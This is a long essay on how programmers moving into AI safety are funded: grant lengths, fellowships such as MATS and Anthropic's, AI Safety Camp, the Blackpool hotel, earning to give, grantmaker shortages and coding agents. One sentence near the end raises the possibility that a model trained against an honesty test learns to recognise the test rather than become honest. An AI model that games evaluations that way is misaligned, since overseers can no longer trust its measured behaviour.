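Much of the money for organisations also pays wages. If an organisation spends $300,000 a year on each employee, including overheads, $160 million covers more than 500 years of work. Employees may also get health insurance and have colleagues to work with. A programmer who wants to work on AI safety and can get hired is usually better off leaving their employer for one of these jobs than for a grant. Such jobs do little for someone whose idea no organisation wants to pursue, or who first needs six months to learn the subject.

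Programmers who are willing to start an organisation can ask for far more. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026 to find founders, offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage. Its smallest grants are as large as BlueDot's largest career transition grants. A programmer who would rather write code than manage people may be tempted to become a founder just to get funding that lasts longer.

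### Why funders keep the grants short

A short grant lets a funder find out whether someone is good at the work before paying for more of it. In Zhang's discussion, one manager wrote that for many weaker applications, the main benefit was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at research. The same money can fund ten people for six months or five for a year, so shorter grants give a funder more of these chances. BlueDot expects its grantees' plans to change, and a short grant limits the loss when a plan fails.

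Small grants to individuals also take a lot of staff time for the amount of money given out. One manager estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Applicants faced delays as a result. Dividing $1 billion into grants of $63,000 would mean choosing almost 16,000 people.

A short grant leaves a smaller share of its term for the project, because resigning and finding the next job take about as long whether the grant lasts six months or twelve. If the job search takes three months, a six-month grant of $48,000 pays for three months of work on the project and a one-year grant of $96,000 pays for nine, so the funder gets three times as much work for twice the money. An engineer who loses unvested shares by leaving loses the same amount with either grant, but that loss is larger relative to the shorter one.

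This calculation is too harsh when the project itself leads to a job. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a software start-up, received three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving, including a week's visit to Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers. He soon accepted an internship at SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the internship led to a full-time job. He told Coefficient Giving that the grant "took a large weight off [his] back" and estimated that he would have moved several months later without it. Robi Rahman studied part-time for four months on a grant while finishing a degree, and later worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

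Coefficient Giving chose these cases for its own website, so they can't show how often such grants succeed. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said in 2023 that they had little evidence on what happened to recipients several years later. The examples suggest that a few months of funding can be enough for someone who wants to join an organisation and has a good chance of being hired. They are weaker evidence about a programmer who needs three years to write one large program.

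That programmer would also spend much of the time alone. The fund's managers acknowledged that their grantees lacked the offices, administrative help and financial security that employees usually have. A visit to a shared office or a weekly call helps a little, but neither replaces a colleague who knows the code. A grantee with six months of funding who expects to wait 54 days for an answer also has to apply for the next grant after about four months, with only that much work to show.

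BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, an early plan for its transition grants, said that the field's biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully, not ideas or funding. For people with rent to pay, that depends partly on how long the funding lasts. A funder could make a short initial grant and promise three months' paid notice before ending support. For the engineer who needs $8,000 a month, the notice would cost the funder $24,000 if the project failed. The engineer could then spend the whole original grant period on the project and look for a job afterwards.

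## Fellowships, short courses and free housing

A programmer on a career transition grant usually works alone, but a fellowship brings several newcomers together and gives each of them a stipend, a computing budget and an experienced researcher as an adviser. Fellowships typically last ten weeks to five months, and in that time each programmer tries to produce something an employer can judge. The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows had a similar arrangement, though most got only room and board.

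The best-known programme is MATS, a nonprofit that has paired newcomers to AI safety with established researchers since late 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a short course in London that teaches programmers the technical skills they need for AI safety research.

### What the programmes pay

The terms below come mainly from MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* and *Summer 2026*, an Anthropic job posting, and OpenAI (2026). ARENA's terms and Anthropic's acceptance rate come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory.

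| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks | 4 months | nearly 5 months | 4–5 weeks |
| Stipend | $1,600 a week | $3,850 a week | monthly, no amount announced | travel, housing and meals only |
| Same rate for a year | $83,200 | $200,200 | – | – |
| Share of US median developer salary | 63% | 150% | – | – |
| Computing budget | up to $4,000 a week | about $15,000 a month | credits for OpenAI's models | – |
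| Cohort | 120 in summer 2026 | over 200 in all since early 2025 | – | about 30 in earlier rounds |
| Acceptance rate | about 5.5% | about 1.6% | – | – |
| Location | Berkeley or London, some remote | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote | London |

MATS also provides housing and meals, so the stipend covers more than its yearly rate suggests. The stipend for twelve weeks is $19,200, or $14,400 after tax at the flat 25% used earlier. The programmer who spends $5,000 a month would normally spend about $13,800 in that time, and less with free housing and meals. A single person can therefore complete the programme without drawing on savings. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* pays more, at $8,400 a month, or $100,800 a year.

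MATS has raised its stipend back to $40 an hour. It had cut the rate from $40 to $30 after feedback from alumni, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. For summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Around 2,200 people applied for that summer's 120 places, so MATS could easily have filled its next cohort at the old rate. The higher stipend may still bring in people who could not have afforded to take a place before.

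A fellowship's computing budget can be worth more than its stipend. A MATS fellow can spend up to $48,000 on computing in 12 weeks. Anthropic's fellows get about $60,000 for computing over four months, nearly as much as their stipend, which Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts at a little over $65,000. A programmer living on a $96,000 grant would have to ask for computing money separately.

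Neither company's fellowship gives full access to its internal systems. Anthropic says its fellows mainly use open-source models and services that anyone can buy, and OpenAI rules out any internal access. This makes it easier for fellows to publish their work and continue it elsewhere. One group of Anthropic fellows released an open-source tool that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

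ARENA requires only Python and some basic mathematics. At 40 hours a week, the five-week course takes 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour Saturdays. An American on the median developer salary who took unpaid leave for it would lose about $12,800. The full curriculum is free online, so a programmer can work through it at home, without the teachers or the other students.

### The case for a short paid trial

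Applications don't predict well who will do well. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five MATS cohorts, found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings.

Part of this may be a statistical artefact. If nearly everyone admitted has a high score, the differences between scores are too small to predict much. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks on everything. Still, an organisation that hires newcomers from their applications alone should expect some bad matches.

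If an organisation spends $300,000 a year on each employee and takes a year to recognise a bad match, it loses most of that money. A 12-week MATS place costs at most $67,200 in stipend and computing, plus food and housing, and may produce useful research even if nobody hires the fellow. It also lets programmers find out whether research suits them before they move a family to California. Someone who has spent ten years building software to a specification may dislike months of experiments that mostly fail.

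The trial is riskier for a programmer who has to resign to take it. Someone on the median developer salary of $133,080 would earn about $30,700 in 12 weeks, which is $11,500 more than the MATS stipend. If the program doesn't lead to a job and they spend three months finding one, they lose another $33,300. An employer who agrees to 12 weeks of unpaid leave removes most of that risk.

MATS also reduces it by offering another six to 12 months of funding. In recent cohorts, the program accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for this extension, which gives them nine to 15 months of support in total.

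Anthropic and OpenAI want these trials to end in a public result, such as a paper, although OpenAI also mentions benchmarks and datasets. Four months is long enough for a programmer to show that they can run a good experiment, but too short to show that they would keep a tool like TransformerLens working for years.

### What graduates did next

MATS reports that 79% of its more than 700 alumni, and 75% of those from before 2026, now work in AI safety and security. It also reports that 10% of its alumni have founded an AI safety organisation. According to Anthropic, over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full time.

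The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, conducted in 2024, drew on answers from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. When asked about one of their publications, 78% thought it possible or likely that they would not have produced it without MATS. A quarter said the programme had brought publication forward by at least a month, but only 8% said it had made the publication much better.

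In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS asked how the programme had helped. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS seems to help people get noticed at least as much as it teaches them, which matters to a capable programmer who knows nobody in the field.

People for whom things went well are more likely to answer such surveys. A more serious problem is that MATS admits about one applicant in 18, and many of those it picks would have done well anyway. If 79 of every 100 fellows end up in AI safety, but 40 of them would have got there without MATS, the programme added 39 people to the field. If 70 would have, it added nine. The surveys cannot distinguish between these cases, because fellows can only guess what they would otherwise have done. Anthropic's hiring figure has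 the same weakness, since the company chose the fellows and probably looks for similar qualities in employees.

The MATS waiting list could provide a comparison group. About 63 people were on it for summer 2026. If applications predict performance as badly as the selection analysis suggests, the people just below the cut-off are probably similar to those just above it. MATS could follow both groups for several years and compare how many work in the field. It would need several cohorts to get a reliable answer, and would have to allow for people who got in on a later attempt.

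The same founder can also appear in several programmes' records. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says on the MATS website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, also count Apollo's two co-founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have helped, so adding up their successes would count the same people twice.

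### Children, mortgages and visas

The engineer with a family, who needed a grant of $117,700 a year, would need about $27,200 for 12 weeks. The MATS stipend is $8,000 short of that. A free room in Berkeley saves the family little, because they still have to pay the mortgage on the home where the partner and children live. Anthropic's $65,000 is more than the $39,200 the same family would need for four months, but hardly any applicants get a place.

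Students and recent graduates find the terms much easier to accept. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of MATS participants were still studying for a degree. They had no senior salary to give up, and many could presumably return to their courses afterwards.

The dates are awkward for people with jobs. MATS sent offers in early to mid-November for a programme starting on 19 January 2027. A senior engineer in Britain who had to give three months' notice could start on time only if their employer released them early.

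MATS may let people arrive late or leave early because of prior commitments, and it considers remote places for people with family obligations if the mentor agrees. Exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities can sometimes work 20 hours a week instead of 40. That could suit a parent, but MATS decides case by case.

Foreign fellows in Berkeley can get a J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors. J-1 holders can't take the part-time option in the United States, and some have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. That could delay the start of an American job they get through the fellowship. MATS suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa, but its summer 2026 programme offered no visa support there. Anthropic accepts remote fellows only if they are in the United States, Britain or Canada, according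 to Built In.

### Residencies for experienced engineers

The stipends are far smaller than the pay senior engineers give up. The engineer in the earlier vesting example, with a salary of $350,000 and $400,000 of shares vesting each year, earns about $173,000 in 12 weeks. In 2026 MATS and Anthropic introduced better-paid programmes for experienced people.

MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a residency that lasts six to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Even the lowest rate is above the median developer salary. Residents also get health insurance, a pension scheme and up to $25,000 for relocation, which can cover a partner and children. They need to spend only a third of their time in a MATS office. They choose their own research, have no fixed limit on computing, and review their progress with the programme's advisers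 about every 12 weeks.

Two years on these terms would give a programmer enough time to build a large piece of research software, which a six-month grant would not. But the residency takes at most 30 people a year, and applicants need a serious research proposal on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

Anthropic opened a residency in November 2026 for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank above senior engineer at most technology companies). It lasts six weeks, three months or six months, and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning, and residents get time to study it. At the top rate, six months pays $250,000, compared with $375,000 for the engineer in the vesting example. Anthropic prefers people to work in San Francisco but allows remote work, especially for shorter placements. An engineer might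 be able to do the six-week version on leave from their job.

These programmes are less useful to a good engineer with ten years at an ordinary company, two children and no research record. The MATS stipend is too low to support the family, and the residencies look for people who have already led ambitious work or can propose their own research. Anthropic's ordinary fellowship pays enough and requires no publications, but the engineer would compete with more than 2,000 applicants.

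### Keeping the day job: AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp lets people try research without leaving their job or degree. Teams meet online for about three months, at hours that suit their members. Whoever proposes a project leads it and chooses the team, so the camp doesn't depend on the few well-known researchers whom other programmes want as mentors. Ten hours a week would add up to about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. That is enough time to find out whether the work is interesting, but not to finish much software.

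Over its first eight editions, the camp had 251 participants in 74 teams. By the organisers' count, six alumni later worked at Apollo Research. One of them said no other programme at the time could have replaced the camp for him. Another participant told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else.

The camp is cheap to run. The organisers drew up a minimal budget of $58,000 for one edition, with $56,000 for two organisers for four months and $2,000 for software. That is less than the maximum stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow. A fuller version, with a third organiser and stipends for about 160 participants, would have cost $313,000. The stipends would have been about $1,000 each, or $1,500 for project leaders, so participants would still have needed another income.

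After FTX collapsed, the camp set aside $255,000 of its grants against possible claims, which in June 2023 meant freezing a year's pay for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave. The other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition as volunteers, with about 150 participants. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

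The organisers later raised barely enough for a minimal tenth edition. They thought their dispute with some funders over AI companies had hurt their chances, and that the camp did not fit the programmes of the largest foundation, which favoured more selective schemes. A sceptic suggested that funders might have had good reasons to doubt the quality of some projects. The camp has survived, and cleverhack lists a round of team applications for November 2026.

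### Cutting the cost of living in Blackpool

Another way to free a programmer's time is to reduce the income they need. In 2018 Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the effective altruism movement, bought a 17-room hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town where property was very cheap. People could live and eat there for free while they studied or worked on projects that might benefit the world. Supporters called it the EA Hotel. It later became a charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research.

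In the hotel's early years, each resident cost it roughly £6,000 a year, or about $7,800, so a $96,000 grant could have housed and fed 12 people for a year. Free room and board also reduces the savings a programmer needs. If it cuts their spending from $5,000 a month to $500, they need $9,000 to cover 18 months instead of $90,000.

The hotel had trouble raising money in 2019, partly because donors found its results hard to judge. Residents worked on many subjects, and some were mainly studying. The AI safety work there included a workshop and an informal conference that Linsefors organised that summer. By 2024 the hotel had housed about 100 people and was still taking residents, with more emphasis on AI safety. Its record consists mostly of residents' own accounts, so, like MATS, it has no comparison group, and it also lacks MATS's long list of publications.

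Cheap housing gives a programmer time but little of what helped MATS fellows get hired. Blackpool is about three hours from London by train and has no cluster of AI laboratories. Residents need a computing budget to train anything large, and foreign visitors can usually stay in Britain for no more than six months. The offer suits a single person with a project that runs on a laptop and no home to pay for elsewhere. A programmer with a mortgage and children who took the free room would still have almost all the same bills.

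## Donating a salary or doing the work, and whether money is the limit

A programmer with low living costs can also give money away. An engineer who earns $350,000 and spends $60,000 could keep the job and donate enough each year to pay most of someone else's salary. This probably does more for AI safety than resigning to work on it if the field needs money. If donors already have more than they can spend, the engineer's time is worth more than the donation. People who advise on such careers have changed their minds about this several times since 2011.

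### The case for paying a specialist

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Money: The Unit of Caring*, retold an old puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering in a soup kitchen. Donating the fee from an extra hour of legal work would have paid someone to serve soup for five hours. Yudkowsky thought that people who really want something done employ full-time specialists. He counted every hour the donor spends earning the money as work for the charity.

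He made an exception for skilled help. If the soup kitchen needs legal work, a lawyer can usefully donate a large block of it, but not a single hour spread over three weeks between other jobs. A programmer who resigns to write AI software fits the exception, because the project needs the skill the employer was paying for. The essay is therefore a better argument against giving a project the odd free evening than against giving it a year. But a Wikimedia volunteer replied that Wikipedia would rather have people's knowledge than their money, and another reader noted that experts can contribute to it five minutes at a time. Open-source projects can also use small contributions, such as bug reports and short fixes.

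The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded in 2011, made earning to give widely known. MacAskill also argued that a programmer who turns down a job at a charity may be replaced by someone nearly as good, while whoever takes a bank job in the programmer's place will probably donate very little. 80,000 Hours soon became more cautious, and in 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a small proportion of people should plan to earn to give in the long term.

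### How good the engineer has to be

Suppose an engineer can donate $120,000 a year and a safety researcher costs $150,000. The donation pays for 0.8 of a researcher. If the engineer resigns and lives on an $80,000 grant, the donation stops, and the grant uses money that could have paid for another 0.53 of a researcher.

($120,000 + $80,000) ÷ $150,000 = 1.33

If money is the limit, direct work is better than donating only if the engineer achieves more than 1.33 such researchers would. The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions, including whether the employer matches donations. Anthropic adds one or three shares to each share an employee donates, depending on how long the employee has worked there.

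| Assumption | Researchers the donation buys | Researchers the grant could have bought | The engineer must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| A researcher costs $300,000, including overheads | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Half of any extra money lies idle | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| The employer matches the donation one for one | 1.6 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| The employer matches it three for one | 3.2 | 0.53 | 3.73 |

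If all extra money lies idle, the donation funds no additional work, and the engineer's grant takes no money from other projects. The engineer then only has to contribute more work than is lost to supervision. Suppose a senior colleague who does the work of two ordinary researchers spends four hours of a 40-hour week supervising the engineer. That takes away the equivalent of 0.2 of a researcher, and almost any competent engineer would contribute more than that.

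MacAskill's argument can raise that bar again. If the engineer takes a post that would otherwise have gone to someone 90% as good, the field gains only 10% of the value of the engineer's work, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. The figures also leave out any good or harm the engineer does in the existing job, which could matter a lot at an AI company.

The hardest number to estimate is how much the engineer would be worth as a researcher, since the engineer has never done the job. Donating is easier to reverse than resigning, because a donor can choose a different project next year, while someone who resigned may have lost unvested shares. A 12-week fellowship during unpaid leave is a fairly cheap way for engineers to test how well they do research before deciding.

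### Scarce people, from 2011 to 2021

When Karnofsky (2011) asked the Singularity Institute about its finances, the staff had no immediate plans for using more money. In online discussions at about that time, a representative said that the institute would immediately hire any suitable programmer it found, and could afford to hire them all if its support continued. One participant thought that ordinary programming skill was easy to buy and that the shortage was of theorists, who would need perhaps 15 years of study in several fields. Another replied that theory and code could not be separated so neatly, because researchers might have to keep building things to find out which ideas worked.

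The institute had also tried to form a research team, but the people it approached turned it down. One of them gave mostly personal reasons.

This was one small charity's experience of hiring at well below industry salaries. A shortage of programmers at $50,000 may disappear at $200,000. Nobody tested that in 2011, so the evidence doesn't show whether the charity lacked suitable candidates or the money to attract them.

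By 2015 Todd was arguing more broadly that funding for effective altruism had grown faster than the number of people interested in it, especially for work on the long-term future, as he recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He expected this to leave organisations short of particular skills. In 2017 and 2018 his charity surveyed leaders of organisations in the movement, who generally reported more trouble finding people than money. They also put such high dollar values on their recent hires that 80,000 Hours later warned readers not to take the figures at face value.

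The leaders surveyed knew their own vacancies well, but their organisations had already found funding. The survey left out people who had given up on a project for lack of money, and few of the vacancies were for programmers.

Around 2019 Todd had wondered whether the number of people was catching up with the money, but in 2021 he decided that it was not. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism and that the total had grown by 37% a year since 2015, while the number of committed people had grown by perhaps 10% to 20%. More than a third of the money was the fortune of FTX's founders. Todd was counting what rich people intended to give, at current market prices, and most of it was not available for grants that year.

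### Scarce money, from 2022 to 2024

Todd objected to how people used his conclusion. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022), he wrote that extra money had been useful throughout and that getting it had never been easy. He thought a twofold change in funders' standards would rarely alter anyone's decision, because the other uncertainties were large, but that a fivefold or tenfold change might.

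Todd's advice holds up fairly well in practice, although the table above seems to contradict it. Halving the value of extra money lowers the threshold from 1.33 to 0.67, which reverses the answer for an engineer exactly as good as the average researcher, but few engineers know what they would be worth in a new field to within a factor of two.

After FTX failed, money became the limit. In mid-2023 John Wentworth, an independent researcher living on a grant, wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that the situation had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new grant programme, had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money. He said most of this was word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund's own accounts supported his claim.

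Engineers who followed the 2021 advice made the funding shortage slightly worse. Each one who stopped donating $120,000 a year and applied for an $80,000 grant widened the shortage by $200,000 a year. A hundred of them would have widened it by $20 million a year, about twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in 2022.

### Idle money and grant evaluators in 2026

By 2026 opinion had swung back to seeing people, rather than money, as the limit. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Singularity Institute, now makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving. In May he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, and that there were too few people to find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without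 that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

By Muehlhauser's figures, an engineer who became a grantmaker would release at least 250 times as much money as they could donate as an engineer, though only about a year earlier than it would have been released anyway. He also disputed MacAskill's point about replacement, at least for this job. He argued that when a strong candidate declined an offer, it usually meant one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. He was advertising vacancies on his own team, but he had to extend the deadline because too few people had applied, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

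The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS and Apollo Research. The fund hires people from the field for a month or two to give away millions based on fairly simple judgements. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop doing it.

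Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might have a funding gap because it wanted other donors, because its next project did not meet his standard, or because his staff had not had time to look at it again. His team also spent much of its time deciding what new organisations the field needed and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

Another reader divided the number of people working full-time on AI safety, about 1,400, by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those 28 worked for companies and needed no grant. The reader suspected that some grantmakers should be doing research. A Coefficient Giving employee thought 1,400 was too low, and said the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them.

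In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager who announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund also doubted that a lack of working hours was the problem. The manager wrote that the field more urgently needed to get better at noticing important things that others had overlooked, and at acting on them. But more staff did allow Coefficient Giving to spend more. As its technical safety team roughly tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the average dollar did about as much good as before, but this is weaker evidence because they were judging their own grants.

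Several applicants found the discussion hard to take. One complained of organisations that say they desperately need people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then reject almost everyone. Most of the applicants endorsed by reviewers in that summer's grantmaking.ai round also received nothing from it. A large foundation can have unspent money while a programmer elsewhere goes back to an ordinary job for lack of $30,000.

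An engineer with $120,000 to donate could pay a capable former colleague directly for 15 months of full-time work at $96,000 a year. The same money would do little in a pool that already has too much. The engineer has watched this person write software for years and can judge them better than a foundation could from a form. Neel Nanda did something similar for the maintainer of TransformerLens.

### Donations from AI company employees

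Much of the expected money belongs to people who work at AI companies. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. It cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and that the company's matching shares would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

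Hardly any of this money can support programmers yet, because the lock-up also stops many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Employees often give through donor-advised funds, accounts that hold a donation until the donor recommends a charity. The law doesn't require a minimum payout from these accounts each year.

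Forecasts of yearly giving vary widely. AsiaOne cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. A sceptic in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that rich people in earlier booms gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, compared with roughly 10% in Ransohoff's estimates, but thought her figure might also be much too low.

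The rate of giving matters a great deal to programmers. Suppose the employees' $76 billion, including the match, keeps its value and a tenth of each year's giving goes to AI safety. If they give away 10% a year, AI safety gets $760 million a year, enough for about 7,900 grants of $96,000. At 1.5%, it gets $114 million, enough for fewer than 1,200.

Even a tenth may be too much to expect. Charities for global health and animal welfare are preparing to ask the same donors for money. Anthropic's own recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two other local charities and a firefighters' toy programme. A programmer who wants to publicly test Anthropic's models might also not want to depend on donors whose savings are in the company's shares.

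### Supervisors and founders

Zurek (2026) collected three years of published evidence on hiring in the field in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Senior researchers who could supervise beginners were scarce, but beginners were not, since fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that because organisations lacked supervisors, they looked for recruits who could already work alone. If each supervisor takes four fellows at a time and two groups a year, 2,000 fellows need 250 supervisors, and the fellows need further guidance after they are hired.

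Zurek, who had worked in AI safety for only four months, warned that much of the evidence came from a few organisations that publish a lot, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving. Both have reasons to want more trainees or more grantmakers. Almost none of the evidence covered what policy organisations needed.

Money can't produce a researcher with ten years' experience in less than ten years, but it can affect what experienced people do. Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. An engineer who has led a team of eight at an ordinary software company may be more useful as a manager than as one more junior researcher. Such engineers struggle to enter the field because most fellowships select for research skill and most organisations want managers who already know the field.

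There is much less evidence about founders. Zurek heard of organisations that had spent a long time looking for a leader, but found no solid data showing a shortage of founders in AI safety, and no start-up programme that had reported one. Most arguments that there is a shortage rely on anecdotes. Founding an organisation also pays no better than research and carries more risk, which may partly explain any shortage. A capable programmer with a mortgage might be willing to start an organisation if a funder guaranteed two years' salary.

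### Computing power and ideas

How much computing power independent programmers can use depends mostly on money. At $2 per chip-hour, the engineer's $120,000 would buy 60,000 chip-hours, about a third of what EleutherAI used to train its 20-billion-parameter model in 2022. That is plenty for experiments on small models, but only the very richest donors could afford to train a model as capable as those of the leading companies.

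A shortage of ideas is harder to fix. In the 2011 discussions, one critic of the Singularity Institute said that safe AI was not ready to be an engineering project because nobody knew how to approach the problem. Others answered that paid researchers working together would still make faster progress than volunteers scattered across the internet.

Programmers now have much more to do. Muehlhauser listed tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning and technology for checking that countries keep an agreement on AI, and said that dozens of new projects needed someone to start them. Competent engineers could start several of these without first solving the theory of safe AI. The critic's objection still applies to someone who wants to build a safe AI far more intelligent than people, because there is no agreed design for one.

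### Do coding agents make full-time work unnecessary?

If agents write most of the code, an engineer might keep earning a salary, donate part of it, and also build the software at weekends. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how far this might be possible.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

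A programmer with eight spare hours a week used to need five years to do as much as a full-time programmer did in one. If output rose as much as coding activity did, the same work would take about 1.8 years. If it rose only as much as releases did, the work would take 3.8 years.

The gap between the two figures is about what we would expect if writing code is a minority of the job. Suppose coding takes 35% of the time to produce a release. Doing it 2.8 times as fast cuts the total time by 22.5%, which allows 29% more releases. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 54%, unless agents also sped up the design, testing and checking. They have begun to do some of that, so the 30% figure may soon be out of date.

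Some research suits AI agents very well. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot for around $100 of rented computing power. He wrote nearly all of it himself because the agents he tried were not much help. Five months later he released autoresearch, in which an agent changes the training code, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the model improves, and tries again. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. Karpathy reported that the agent tried some 700 changes to nanochat in two days and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11%.

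An engineer with a day job could start such a run before going to bed. But Karpathy had many years of experience training neural networks, and enough money to have spent months on the groundwork. He had already written the program and chosen a score that a computer could calculate in five minutes. Many questions in AI safety have no such score. If an agent is trying to raise a model's score on an honesty test, for example, a higher score may mean that the model has become more honest or that it has learned to recognise the test. Someone has to read the results and think about them, sometimes for days, which is difficult in half-hour sessions after work.

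Checking also becomes a larger part of the job as code takes less work to write. If a maintainer spent ten minutes per model confirming that TransformerLens reads its 9,000 models correctly, the work would take 1,500 hours, or three-quarters of a full-time year. Automated tests can do much of this, but a subtle mistake in a research tool may produce a plausible wrong answer instead of a crash, and researchers may build on it before anyone notices.

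Agents could still change the calculation for the engineer with $120,000 to donate. If weekend work with agents achieved half as much as full-time work with them, resigning would add only the other half. If money is the limit, the engineer would then have to be worth more than 2.67 researchers to justify leaving, twice the earlier figure. Half currently seems optimistic for someone who has eight hours a week and uses part of that time to find out what the agents did since the last session.
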